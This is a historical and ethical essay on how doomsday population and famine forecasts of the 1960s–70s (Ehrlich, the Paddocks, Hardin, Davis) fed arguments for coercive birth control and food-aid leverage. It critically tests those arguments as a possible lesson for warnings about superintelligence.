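# Coercive population control, doomsday forecasts and the lesson for AI risk

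## What was forecast, and how forecasts became an argument for force

Coercive population control means using force or threats, or withholding necessities, to make people have fewer children. Its best-known cases are India's sterilization campaign of 1976–77 and China's one-child policy. For years before both, biologists, economists and officials, many of them American, warned that the world's population was outgrowing its food and that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. Famine on that scale never came, but some of those who predicted it had concluded that governments had no time to wait for couples to choose smaller families.

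Some researchers and company heads now warn of a catastrophe from superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks), and they too say that time is short. To judge whether their warnings could also lead to coercive measures, we need to know whether the earlier warnings did and, if so, how.

### Why alarm rose after 1945

Populations in Asia, Africa and Latin America grew quickly after the Second World War because deaths fell very fast and births did not. Bongaarts (2009), in *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, attributes the fall in deaths to the spread of medical technology such as immunization and antibiotics. Average life expectancy across these regions rose from 41 years in the early 1950s to 64 by the early 2000s, while women still had about six children each through the 1950s. Europe and North America had already gone from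 high birth and death rates to low ones, a change demographers call the demographic transition, but their populations had generally grown more slowly during it.

In *The Population Bomb*, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968) used Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, as his example. The island began using DDT against malarial mosquitoes in 1946. Its death rate fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954 and 8 when he wrote.

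World population grew by 2.0 to 2.1 percent in every year from 1963 to 1970, according to FRED's *Population Growth for World* (2025), a table of World Bank data. Roser, Ritchie and Samborska put the peak at 2.2 percent, in 1964, and the 2023 rate at 0.9 percent. At 2 percent a year, a population doubles in 35 years. By Ehrlich's figures, the doubling from one billion to two had taken about 80 years. Bongaarts dates the start of the rapid fall in Asian and Latin American fertility to the late 1960s, so *The Population Bomb* came out at about the time its main trend began to turn. Ehrlich compared those who pointed to falling birth rates to people who see spring coming because one December night is two degrees warmer than the last.

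The usual measure of childbearing is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a given year's birth rates. Replacement level is the rate at which each generation just replaces itself, about 2.1 where few people die young and higher where many do. A population with many young people keeps growing for decades after fertility falls to replacement, because it has many future parents. Demographers call this population momentum. Bongaarts estimates that if fertility had dropped to replacement overnight in 2005, the developing regions outside China would still have grown by half or more by 2050, partly because of falling death rates.

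Momentum also limits how much any birth-control measure can do quickly. If a government immediately cut births by a quarter in a country with 40 births a year per thousand people, the population five years later would be about 5 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. The difference would consist entirely of small children, who eat little. Even a ruthless programme begun in 1970 could therefore have done little about a famine forecast for 1975.

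India's harvests failed in 1965 and again in 1966. According to Ehrlich, the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop, nine million tons, to India in 1966, when the world had 2 percent less food per person than the year before. Writers still disagree about how close India came to famine. Pielke, in *The Global Population Crisis that Never Was*, accepts that the monsoon failed two years running, for the first time since 1904–05, but says that India was not facing famine and that its government said so at the time. He thinks the country got through mainly by growing more food and distributing it better. That may be right, but because India received so much American wheat, the absence of famine is weak evidence that it would have avoided one without the shipments.

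### The forecasts and what happened

The forecasters gave dates for the famines they predicted. The brothers William and Paul Paddock put theirs in the title of a 1967 best-seller, *Famine 1975!*. That December, *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967), a Reuters report in the Montreal Gazette, described an article in which Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve between 1970 and 1985. *The Population Bomb*, published five months later, placed the famines in the 1970s. The revised edition of 1971 changed this to the 1970s and 1980s, and added that at least ten million people would starve in each year of the 1970s. In all three versions, Ehrlich expected the deaths to happen despite any crash programmes.

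Ehrlich relied on specialists. Raymond Ewell could not see how India would feed another 200 million people by 1980, though he thought it might be able to by 1990 and would be able to by 2000. He therefore disagreed with the optimists by only ten or twenty years, and the case for urgency depended on that difference. Louis Bean, who had studied eighteen years of Indian grain figures, told a conference on hunger that India could produce at most 93 to 95 million tons for the time being. He gave two-to-one odds that output would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years.

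People who were raising food output worried about population growth too. Scientific American's *Another Inconvenient Truth* quotes the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize acceptance speech of Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder most closely linked with the Green Revolution's high-yielding crops. Borlaug said that there could be no permanent progress against hunger until those fighting for more food and those fighting for population control joined forces.

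Famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million from 1970 to 2022, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* (2025). These figures are approximate and include only famines that killed more than 100,000 people each. *The Next 2 Billion* (Lam, 2025) finds that food production grew faster than population in every region over the last sixty years. Population growth alone does not explain the famines that did occur. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) reports that prices soared in Bangladesh in 1974 although food per person had not fallen, and it traces many of the century's worst famines to wars and totalitarian governments. Famine has not gone away, and the World Peace Foundation finds that it killed as many people in the last five years as between 1990 and 2000.

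Famine counts leave out the people whom chronic malnutrition kills, but Ehrlich did count them when he cited an estimate of three and a half million starvation deaths in 1968, mostly of children. He also forecast a substantial rise in the world's death rate, which instead fell from 12 per thousand in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's hostile 2026 obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*. His warnings are hard to credit with averting the famines forecast for the 1970s, since he had said that no crash programme could avert them. Forty years after *The Population Bomb* was published, Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote that it had flaws but was still a useful way to look at food, energy and the environment.

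### A scale from information to force

Coercion here means getting people to comply by force, by threat or by withholding things they need. Measures to lower birth rates vary in how coercive they are, and the simplest way to judge this is to ask what happens to a person who refuses.

| Measure | What happens to someone who refuses |
|---|---|
| Information and free or cheap contraceptives | Nothing |
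| Payment for accepting sterilization or contraception | She goes without the payment |
| Penalties, such as fines or the loss of a job, housing or rations | She loses something she had or needs |
| Physical force | The procedure goes ahead anyway |

Payments are harder to judge. A sum that a salaried couple would ignore may decide whether a landless family eats this month. People disagree about whether offering it to that family is coercive, even after looking at the details.

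A target is a number of sterilizations or contraceptive users that an official or health worker must deliver. Clients remain formally free to refuse, but an official whose pay or post depends on meeting the target has a reason to make refusing difficult. A programme can therefore become more coercive, and move down the table, without any change in the law. *Regulating Reproduction in the Era of the Planetary “Population Bomb”*, a chapter from a history of reproductive politics in India, describes numerical targets as a hallmark of the Indian programme, along with payments to "acceptors" and to the "motivators" who brought them in. They took shape before the Emergency, the period from June 1975 to March 1977 when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties.

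Most governments outside China ran voluntary programmes that offered information and subsidized contraceptives. Bongaarts contrasts these with China's one-child policy, which he calls coercive and unpopular.

### The argument from emergency

Ehrlich wanted population control in the United States by "compulsion if voluntary methods fail". The reasoning behind proposals of this kind has five steps:

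1. A catastrophe is coming.
2. Time is short.
3. Voluntary means are too slow.
4. Compulsion would work.
5. Compulsion would do less harm than the catastrophe.

Later sections test each step against the record. The argument needs all five, and a forecast supplies only the first two. Suppose that *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *D* the harm it would do. Let *r* be the share of that harm that compulsion would prevent over and above voluntary means, and *C* the harm that compulsion itself does. Then force is worth its cost only if

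*p* × *r* × *D* > *C*.

Someone who is certain that 300 million people will starve knows *p* and has a fair idea of *D*. He still knows nothing about *r*, and momentum suggests that for a famine five years away *r* is small. (This is a sum of consequences and nothing else. Anyone who holds that a government may not sterilize people against their will at any price gets off before the fifth step.)

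Ehrlich closed his book with a chapter on the possibility that he was wrong. He offered a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the safe bet because the believer loses nothing if there is no God. Ehrlich argued that action would save the world if he was right, and would still leave people better fed, better housed and happier if he was wrong. This assumes that acting on a false forecast does no harm, which sets *C* at zero. That is nearly true of free clinics and better farming, and the wager is a decent argument for them. But it is a poor argument for compulsion, which Ehrlich held in reserve, because it ignores the harm to people operated on against their will.

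### Three claims about alarm and policy

People who tell this history often conflate three claims: that alarm led governments to adopt coercive policies they would not otherwise have adopted, that officials used alarm to justify policies they wanted for other reasons, and that alarm silenced objections. The distinction matters for the lesson because more accurate forecasts would have helped a great deal if alarm caused the policies, but much less if it was a pretext.

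Charles Mann, a writer whom Pielke quotes, claims that *The Population Bomb* fuelled a crusade against population growth that led to human rights abuses around the world. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that the book sold more than two million copies but judges its impact fleeting. The Indian government had already taken up family planning in its First Five Year Plan, which *Regulating Reproduction in the Era of the Planetary “Population Bomb”* dates to 1952, sixteen years before Ehrlich's book. Indian planners tied smaller families to national development. Leaders of the women's movement had their own reasons to support family planning. Durgabai Deshmukh, the only woman on the planning commission, secured a welfare board with a budget of 40 million rupees, 6 million of it for family planning, and middle-class volunteers saw birth control as a service they owed to poorer women and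 to the new nation. China's leaders also had their own development plans and population thinkers, and did not need Ehrlich's book to draw their attention to birth rates.

Alarm about population growth was older than Ehrlich, so it may still have contributed to coercion. He took his title from a pamphlet that the Hugh Moore Fund, an American foundation, first issued in 1954 and distributed in over two million copies. In India, fears of a "population bomb" grew through the 1960s, and the same history links them to more intense pressure on lower-caste and poor women. Alarm probably enlarged an existing programme and made it harsher.

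The best evidence for the claim about pretext concerns food aid. By Pielke's account, President Lyndon Johnson wanted to use American food to support India's industrial development, met opposition in Congress, and in the autumn of 1965 began to speak of a world food crisis brought on by population growth. When he met Indira Gandhi in March 1966, the Indian delegation observed that "the need must be somewhat overplayed" to get a response in the United States. Johnson then shipped the wheat on condition that India speed up a family planning campaign that *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* calls "already vigorous". Both governments therefore had a use for the alarm, but this does not show that either used it as cover for forced sterilization, which came a decade later.

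Experts objected early. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* describes how the Population Association of America, the demographers' professional body, devoted a dinner session in 1949 to criticism of Osborn and Vogt, two earlier writers with views like Ehrlich's. In his 1968 address as the association's president, Ansley Coale challenged the idea that more people must mean more pollution. But these demographers were talking among themselves. Ehrlich, meanwhile, told his readers that professors who asked for more research were like people downwind of a forest fire who sit down to study new ways of fighting fires. This comparison gave his readers a reason to stop listening to critics.

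The women the programmes were meant for also objected. In June 1960 S. K. Khan, an honorary family planning worker, could not hold a meeting in the north Indian village of Mahomedpur because of a rumour that her colleagues would give injections and stop all births. She reported "a certain amount of antagonism" and explained to the women what the programme stood for, but she had no mandate to help them with anything else.

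## The case scientists made for compulsory birth control

The sociologist Kingsley Davis gave the best defence of the third step of the argument from emergency, that voluntary means are too slow, although he thought governments could do without direct compulsion. In *Population Policy*, published in Science in November 1967, he examined the family planning programmes of the day and concluded that they could not control population growth even if they worked perfectly.

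### What couples want

More than thirty countries then had programmes or were planning them, and nearly all relied on supplying contraceptives to married women who wanted no more children. Such a programme can prevent only unwanted births. If women have 6.5 children on average but want 4.5, it can lower the average only to 4.5.

Davis calculated that the population of Taiwan, which family planners held up as their great success, would still grow by nearly 3 percent a year with 4.5 births per woman and a life expectancy of 70. If Taiwanese women came to want only 3.4 children, the number that white American women called ideal in 1966, the population would double every 41 years. In three villages surveyed in India and Java, the ideal was between 4.0 and 4.3 children.

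Davis gave the programme little credit for the fall in Taiwan's birth rate, which had begun earlier. Annual births per thousand women of childbearing age fell from 211 in 1951 to 170 in 1963, before the main campaign got going, and then to 149 in 1966. The decline sped up after 1963, from under 2 percent a year to over 4, and Davis accepted that the campaign might explain part of this, because births dropped fastest in Taichung, where it began. But Taiwan was also industrializing quickly, and families in its crowded cities had good reasons of their own to stay small. By the end of 1966, fewer than one woman in ten had received an intrauterine device from the programme.

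Davis wanted governments to change people's reasons for wanting children. They could pay people to be sterilized, make abortion free, charge a large fee for a marriage licence, tax children, and stop giving parents tax breaks and priority for public housing. They could also give women equal pay and schooling, so that more of them would have interests outside the home. Most of these measures apply pressure through money or opportunity, but Davis also wrote that there "could be" a requirement to abort illegitimate pregnancies, and that women could be required to take jobs. He offered both requirements as possibilities and defended neither.

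Davis thought direct controls such as compulsory sterilization and abortion were generally unnecessary, and observed that the word "compulsory" guarantees violent opposition. He also described how a government could make family life hard enough to cut births, by keeping housing scarce, holding wages down and providing few nurseries. He called this a "catalogue of horrors" that no government would adopt for the purpose, and urged research into attractive alternatives to large families. An argument for force that cites him only on the failure of voluntary programmes leaves out most of his proposals.

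Davis was right that contraceptives alone cannot take births below the number of children people want, but he badly underestimated how far that number could fall without compulsion. Although he expected it to fall as countries modernized, he took the American figure of 3.4 as a good guide to where it would settle, and he believed that rich countries got down to replacement only in hard times. Reason reports from United Nations figures that fertility is now below replacement in more than half of all countries, which have over two-thirds of the world's people. China used force, but most of the others did not.

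### Hardin's pasture

A year after Davis, the biologist Garrett Hardin tried to show in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) why free choice about children must end badly. He asked readers to imagine a pasture open to all. Each herder who adds an animal keeps the whole profit from it, while all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing.

In an invented example, ten herders keep ten animals each on one pasture, which feeds all hundred well enough that each is worth 100. Every animal beyond the hundredth lowers the value of every animal by 1.

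| | Animals on the pasture | Value of each | Income of a herder with ten | Income of a herder with eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps ten | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | – |
| One herder adds an animal | 101 | 99 | 990 | 1,089 |
| Everyone adds an animal | 110 | 90 | – | 990 |

The first herder to add an animal gains 89, and the other nine together lose 90. Once all ten have added one, each is worse off than at the start. But no herder gains by going back alone, because he would earn 910 with ten animals instead of 990 with eleven. Herders keep adding animals until each has about eighteen and earns roughly 360.

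Hardin thought that children in a welfare state were like the extra animals, because parents enjoy having them while the public pays much of the cost. He also thought that appeals to conscience would defeat themselves. People who respond to the appeal have fewer children and people who ignore it have more, so with each generation fewer people are left who would respond. (This requires children to take after their parents in such matters, by inheritance or upbringing, far more reliably than they do.)

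Hardin therefore wanted rules, which he described as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He pointed out that nobody stops bank robbers by appealing to their sense of responsibility. His idea of coercion was broad and included parking meters and taxes, which make a choice more expensive without forbidding it. He said that people would have to give up the freedom to breed, but he named no tax, quota or operation that would take it away. So the essay doesn't propose forced sterilization, but it does call for more than something like parking meters, since a fee that enough people are willing to pay would leave that freedom in place.

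The model fits families only partly. Most of the harm from a herder's extra animal falls on other people, but parents feed, house and bring up their own children. Where most of the burden falls on them, they have a reason to stop having more. Davis's account of Taiwan fits Hardin's argument poorly, because crowding on the island hurt the parents of large families themselves, and births fell without any rule limiting them. The public pays for schools and clinics, but children grow up to pay taxes. Pollution is a better case for Hardin, since a family suffers almost none of the harm from its own waste.

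Even real pastures often escape the tragedy. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, documented villages that had preserved common grazing land for centuries through rules that the users made and policed themselves. Her work supports Hardin's view that a commons needs rules, but gives little support for imposing them from outside.

### Birth licences and fertility agents

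The economist Kenneth Boulding had already designed a rule of the kind Hardin wanted. In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964), he suggested that governments issue tradable licences to have children. Each woman would receive enough for about 2.2 children, perhaps in certificates worth a tenth of a child. She would start with 22, and each birth would use up ten. A woman who wanted three children would have to buy eight more, and one who wanted a single child could sell twelve. Boulding believed this would fix the total number of births while leaving people as free as possible within that limit. He thought it might also reduce inequality, because the rich would buy certificates from the poor.

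He knew that people found the idea comic, but he meant it seriously. It is a clever way to share out a fixed number of births, and it is kinder than a uniform limit to people who badly want a large family. But trading certificates doesn't settle what the government should do when a woman is pregnant and has no licence. It can fine her, but if she is poor, that may mean taking what her children live on. It can force her to have an abortion, or it can let the birth go ahead and lose control of the total.

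In a 1968 article, the physiologist Melvin Ketchel proposed avoiding the problem of enforcement by lowering everyone's fertility at once. A government would add a substance to city water supplies that reduced fertility by a chosen amount, from 5 to 75 percent. No such substance existed, but Ketchel thought one might be ready for testing after five to fifteen years of research. Under his plan, most couples would still have children, and officials would not have to decide who could be a parent or force anyone to go to a clinic.

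That is an advantage over licences and quotas, but equal doses would not have equal effects. A couple who conceive easily might wait a few extra months, while a couple who already have difficulty might never have a child. Judged by what happens to people who refuse, the plan is also among the most coercive on record, because they could refuse only by finding other water to drink.

### What Ehrlich recommended

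In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich also raised the idea of putting sterilants in water or staple foods, with the government rationing the antidote. He told readers who found this appalling that they could relax, because no such substance existed. He dropped the idea for that practical reason rather than a moral one. Critics still cite it as his policy, though Townhall's *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, says more carefully that he "floated" it.

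He proposed milder measures at home. He wanted higher taxes on families with children, taxes on cribs and diapers, and payments to men who accepted sterilization. A powerful new federal department would take "whatever steps are necessary" to reach a reasonable population size. If all this failed, he was prepared to use compulsion. Two years later, in a 1970 interview quoted by Townhall, he said more bluntly that the government should "legislate the size of the family" if persuasion did not work, and jail people who had too many children.

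Ehrlich wanted to begin with Americans because he believed the United States must be able to tell other countries "do as we are doing", according to *U.S. Population Growth and Family Planning*, a review of the debate at the time. The review reports that people also argued for American restraint on the grounds that the country had some 6 percent of the world's people in 1966 but used 34 percent of the world's energy.

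He went much further on India, where he endorsed force before milder measures had failed. When the Indian health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, suggested sterilizing all men with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and helped by sending helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause", and he was clearly giving his own view rather than surveying other people's ideas.

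*Ecoscience* (1977), a textbook that Ehrlich wrote with his wife Anne and the physicist John Holdren, has a chapter on population policy that covers compulsory sterilization after a second or third child, contraceptive capsules implanted under a woman's skin and removable with official permission, and sterilants in drinking water. The book treats the sterilant sceptically, listing the safety requirements it would have to meet and noting that nobody seemed to be developing one. The three wrote that they much preferred milder ways of influencing family size, along with access to birth control for everyone. When Barack Obama chose Holdren as his science adviser in 2009, opponents nonetheless circulated pages from the chapter as Holdren's programme.

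But the chapter also defends discussing compulsion, on the grounds that some countries might have to use it if birth rates did not fall quickly. It reports a legal opinion that the American constitution would permit compulsory abortion if the population crisis became severe enough. The chapter treats compulsion as a last resort, but an alarming forecast could lead governments to use it rather quickly.

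### Berelson's test

Bernard Berelson ran the Population Council, an American organization that promoted family planning abroad, so Davis's attack was aimed partly at him. He replied in Science in February 1969 with "Beyond Family Planning", which sorted the proposals then in circulation into eight groups and judged each group by six criteria. He asked whether the technology was ready and whether governments could get the measure accepted, administer it and afford it. He also asked whether it was ethically acceptable and likely to work.

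One of Berelson's groups, involuntary fertility control, included Ketchel's agent, Boulding's licences, Chandrasekhar's compulsory sterilization and Davis's required abortions. He rated the group high on likely effect and affordability and low on the other four criteria. The technology for Ketchel's agent did not exist. Surgeons already knew how to sterilize people, but Berelson doubted that governments had the political support or the staff to impose sterilization on whole populations.

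Berelson rated cash incentives and tax penalties as technically easy, but hard to administer and uncertain in effect. A poor country with few birth records and few income-tax payers would struggle to run a child tax. Penalties also hurt children who are already born. He considered broad social changes, such as more schooling, more ethical and thought they would probably lower births in the long run, but they were slow and expensive. He judged better education about population and wider voluntary services the most feasible, and expected them to have moderate effects. He concluded that there was no easy replacement for family planning programmes and that they should grow.

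Berelson had a stake in that conclusion, but his test still exposes a gap in the argument from emergency. He rated coercive measures as highly effective on the assumption that governments could carry them out, yet he had just rated their ability to do so as low. A state too weak to run rural clinics would have to find, examine and operate on millions of unwilling people.

His article and others like it have been easy to misuse. A month after it came out, Frederick Jaffe's *Memorandum to Bernard Berelson* (1969) included a table of measures to reduce American fertility. The table is headed "Examples of Proposed Measures", but because Jaffe was a vice-president of Planned Parenthood, anyone who sees it on its own may take it for that organization's plan.

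### Who had agreed?

The philosopher Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center for bioethics, replied to the advocates of compulsion in "Ethics and Population Limitation" (Science, 1972). He weighed three values, freedom, justice, and security or survival, and put freedom first. He therefore argued that people who want to restrict the choice to have children must prove their case, and that a government must give voluntary methods a full trial before trying anything else, then use the least coercive measure that would work. Callahan left open the possibility of compulsion in an emergency, but he asked for evidence that voluntary methods had failed and that the danger was grave enough to justify it.

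Davis replied that societies already regulate explosives, dangerous drugs and natural resources, and that people who would force every worker in an industry to join a union balk at limiting births. He asked why reproduction should be exempt. The usual liberal answer is that the state may regulate conduct that harms others but must leave private conduct alone. *Foundations of Fertility Policy (1974)* concedes that this line may never be drawn exactly, though the Supreme Court had relied on it in its decisions on contraception and abortion. A birth clearly affects other people, but limiting explosives does not require the state to operate on anyone's body, and this difference seems more important than which acts are private.

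Hardin had tried to meet the objection about freedom by requiring a majority of those affected to agree. That condition is stricter than many of his readers noticed. Ehrlich wanted Washington to press India into sterilizing fathers of three, but neither his book nor Hardin's essay reported any vote among those fathers. Any agreement between the two governments would have been made by people who were not going to have the operation.

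A domestic majority can also impose coercion that isn't truly mutual. Suppose that 70 percent of voters already have two children or fewer and want no more. They can pass a strict two-child limit that applies to everyone but requires no sacrifice from them and restricts only the other 30 percent. Each of Hardin's herders, by contrast, gives up an animal he wanted in return for the others doing the same. To satisfy the spirit of Hardin's rule, a government would need the consent of people who wanted larger families and expected the limit to leave them worse off. Hardin set out no procedure for obtaining that consent.

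### The dispute over Ehrlich in 2026

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Obituaries generally mentioned both his standing in biology and his failed forecasts. Mongabay (2026), an environmental news site, credited his work on extinction and habitat loss but said his predictions of famine had proved too stark. The geographer Danny Dorling (2026) wrote in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that Ehrlich's excessive emphasis on population growth had influenced oppressive policies. Population Connection (2026), the campaign group he had co-founded, praised his "steadfast commitment to sounding alarms".

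On 18 November the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), a leading American journal, published a tribute that called Paul Ehrlich a visionary. Jerusalem Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, complained on 3 December that the tribute gave only one paragraph to *The Population Bomb* and put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She thought a journal that praised his vision should explain what it was, including the helicopters for India. If her description is accurate, the complaint is fair, because a scientific retrospective should weigh a person's work and most people knew Ehrlich for this book.

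Some of the charges against Ehrlich are overstated. Demsas writes that he wanted to sterilize every man "who he decided had had enough children", but Chandrasekhar made that decision and chose the limit of three. Davis reported in 1967, before Ehrlich's book appeared, that India's new health minister hoped to make sterilization compulsory, so Ehrlich backed an idea that was already circulating in Delhi. He is responsible for backing it, which is bad enough, but that does not make him the cause of what India did eight years later.

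Breakthrough Journal accuses Ehrlich of "inspiring China's one-child policy" and holds him responsible for tens of millions of forced abortions and infanticides. It does not show that anyone in Beijing acted on his book. Townhall claims only that the policy's designer drew on a body of work that Ehrlich had helped popularize.

Critics also bring up Ehrlich's 1980 bet with the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich chose $1,000 worth of five metals and wagered that their inflation-adjusted prices would rise over ten years. They fell by more than half, and he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet counts against his belief in growing scarcity, although ten years of metal prices are a small sample. Even if he had won, the result would not have shown whether compulsion was justified. In 2023, according to Breakthrough Journal, Ehrlich said that he had made some mistakes, "but no basic ones".

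## Famine triage, lifeboat ethics and food aid as leverage

India depended on American wheat in the 1960s, which gave the United States a quieter way to press it than the helicopters Ehrlich had proposed sending. President Lyndon Johnson released the wheat in small instalments and asked for policy changes in return. Other Americans thought India was beyond help and wanted the shipments to stop.

### Sorting the hungry

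When a field hospital has more wounded than its doctors can treat, the doctors practice triage. They pass over those who will die even with treatment and those who will live without it, and they treat the rest. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, urged the US government to apply triage to hungry countries. The PorPor Books Blog lists several of the countries they named.

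| Class | In the field hospital | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't be saved" | Will die even if treated | India, Egypt, Haiti |
| "Walking wounded" | Will live without treatment | Libya, the Gambia |
| Can be saved | Will live if treated at once | Pakistan, Tunisia |

To send food to a country that could not be saved, the Paddocks wrote, "is to throw sand in the ocean".

This sorting depended on a forecast that grain would be very scarce. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* of October 1968, the Paddocks expected that from 1975 the United States would not have enough left for the hungry countries after feeding its own people and supplying its paying customers. They assumed that Canada, Australia and Argentina would send little. They knew of Norman Borlaug's high-yielding wheat but judged it insufficient to save India. They also counted "inadequate leadership" among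 the causes that made disaster inevitable, so they had to assume that bad governments would not improve.

In *On the Survival of People and Nations*, the philosopher Ernest Partridge (1980) attacked that last assumption. The Paddocks had praised the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos as Asia's freest democracy, and five years later Marcos imposed martial law. Having so misjudged a government they admired, they had little ground for certainty about the countries they had given up on. Partridge also pointed out that hunger in a country, unlike the survival of a wounded soldier, comes in degrees and strikes some groups harder than others. And a soldier the doctors pass over can do nothing about it, but nobody could expect India to watch quietly while American ships unloaded grain in Pakistan.

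Although Partridge rejected triage, he defended using food aid as a lever for birth control. He thought donors should keep reviewing their decisions and might have to tell a government that if it left births to God, it must also leave feeding people to God.

### Fifty people in a lifeboat

Garrett Hardin went further than the Paddocks, who would have fed Pakistan and Tunisia. *Lifeboat Ethics* (Hardin, 1974) compares each rich country to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for 60, surrounded by 100 swimmers. If all the swimmers climb in, the boat holds 150 and sinks. If ten do, the boat has no margin left for accidents, and someone must turn away the other 90. Hardin preferred to admit nobody. As in his essay on the commons, he thought conscience was self-defeating, because a passenger who gave up his seat out of guilt would be replaced by someone who felt none.

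He then added population growth. The United States had 210 million people in 1973 and was growing by 0.8 percent a year. Hardin paired it with seven poorer countries, including Colombia, Pakistan and Thailand, which he took to have a combined 210 million people and to be growing by 3.3 percent. If everyone shared equally and those rates lasted 87 years, 420 million Americans would be sharing with 3.54 billion others, more than eight for each American. He conceded that the rates might change, but he expected the American rate to fall much faster. Fifty years later the seven countries had somewhat under 600 million people, about half of what growth at 3.3 percent would have produced, and women in Thailand were having fewer children than women in the United States.

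In a version of the essay written for BioScience the same year, Hardin argued that food aid creates what he called a ratchet. In his account, a poor country without aid grows until its crops fail, then famine reduces its population to a number that its land can feed. If donors send food, the population keeps growing from its higher level, and the next crop failure threatens more people. Each rescue has to be larger than the last, until the donors can no longer manage it. Hardin therefore opposed plans for a world food bank. He added that rulers who could count on a rescue would have no reason to store grain in good years, which is a fair worry even for people who reject the rest of his argument.

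An invented example shows what the ratchet depends on. A country of 10 million people has a crop failure that leaves food for 9 million, so a million people die unless aid feeds them. In either case, the population then grows by 2.5 percent a year, Hardin's figure for poor countries. After ten years there are 12.8 million people if aid came and 11.5 million if it did not. Suppose the crops then fail again, leaving food for only 9 million, and no aid comes in either case. Over the two famines, 3.8 million people die if the country received aid the first time and 3.5 million if it did not, a difference of about 300,000.

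But if both good and bad harvests grow by 4 percent a year in the meantime, the second failure leaves food for 13.3 million people and nobody has to starve, so the early shipment has saved a million lives. The ratchet therefore works only if harvests lag behind population, which was the forecast Hardin started from.

Famine would also have to kill on an enormous scale to hold a population down. By Hardin's figures, India was adding 15 million people a year. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million, and a famine of that size in 1974 would have offset about ten weeks of India's growth.

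Hardin warned that foreign aid might let India grow from 600 million people to 1.2 billion in 28 years. He believed that every Indian life saved with outside food or medicine made life worse for other Indians. India passed 1.2 billion around 2010, only about eight years later than he feared, but he was badly wrong about how this growth would affect Indians. By then they were living some fifteen years longer than in 1974, and their average income had roughly tripled.

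### Was the boat full?

Opponents of these ideas often shared the alarm behind them. In *Fear of Trying*, a World Bank draft replying to both triage and lifeboat ethics, Berg (1975) said there had been warning signals about food and population for at least a decade. As late as 1980, Partridge expected far more people to need food aid than donors could feed.

In 1974, though, there was enough grain to feed the countries most at risk. Religion Online's *The Ethics of Triage* cites an estimate by A. H. Boerma, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, that the five most threatened countries, including India, would be short 8 to 12 million tons of grain the next year. The United States alone would produce over 212 million tons in 1974–75, so the shortfall was 4 to 6 percent of its output. Americans were also using eight pounds of grain to produce each pound of beef. Hardin could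 answer that the shortfall would grow every year, but that argument depends on what happens to birth rates.

William Murdoch and Allan Oaten, who worked at the same Californian university as Hardin, took up that question in "Population and Food" (BioScience, 1975). They argued that birth rates in poor countries fall when ordinary families become more secure, because fewer of their children die and parents rely less on sons to support them in old age. Birth rates had already fallen in Sri Lanka and South Korea, among other places. If they were right, Hardin had the effect of hunger backwards, and withholding food could keep population growth high, because parents who expect some of their children to die have more of them. Their evidence came from comparing countries, which makes it hard to separate the effect of child survival from that of schooling or income. Even if they were right, shipping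 grain would not necessarily lower birth rates, and cheap imports can hurt poor farmers by pushing down the prices they get.

Hardin assumed that people in the boat who refuse to help do no wrong to those in the water. The philosopher Onora Nell disagreed in *Lifeboat Earth* (1975, reprinted in *Justice Across Boundaries*, 2016, under her later name, Onora O'Neill). She started from a right that most of Hardin's readers would grant, the right not to be killed without justification. She argued that if a lifeboat has enough food and water for everyone, passengers who divide the supplies in a way that causes someone to die have killed that person. Similarly, people in rich countries whose decisions about trade and investment lead to famine deaths may share the blame for them, and they have a duty to try to prevent and postpone such deaths. The argument is weaker when there is too little for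 everyone, since some people will then die however the supplies are shared. Boerma's figures suggest that the world had enough food for everyone in 1974.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve even where there is enough food. By his figures, Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years and 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending drove up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages did not keep pace. Other scholars distrust the harvest statistics and think the shortage was much worse. Whoever is right about Bengal, famine depends on who can obtain food as well as on how much exists. Hardin's lifeboat metaphor places an Indian landowner in the same danger as the labourers he hires, although only the labourers are likely to starve.

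Sen's finding also suggests a remedy that the lifeboat metaphor leaves out, which is to give people an income so they can buy food. When drought ruined harvests in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the state government employed millions of people on public works, and the state avoided a major famine.

### Johnson's short tether

Johnson treated India as a country that could be saved. His secret order of December 1965, *Critical Indian Food Situation*, put all the resources of the American government at the disposal of officials planning how to prevent mass starvation there. In March 1966, his government planned to spend $1 billion on food for India over eighteen months, according to a White House briefing (The American Presidency Project, 1966).

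But Johnson would not let India count on the grain. When a long-term agreement under Food for Peace, the American programme that sold surplus crops on easy terms, ran out in 1965, he replaced it with short agreements and decided on each new one after seeing what India had done. People called this the short-tether policy.

Most of Lyndon Johnson's demands concerned farming. The Globalist's *US-India Dealing with Monsoon Failure* describes how he sent Orville Freeman, his secretary of agriculture, to get India to commit to developing its agriculture quickly. In November 1965, Freeman and the Indian food minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, agreed in Rome that India would invest more in farming and use more fertilizer and better seed.

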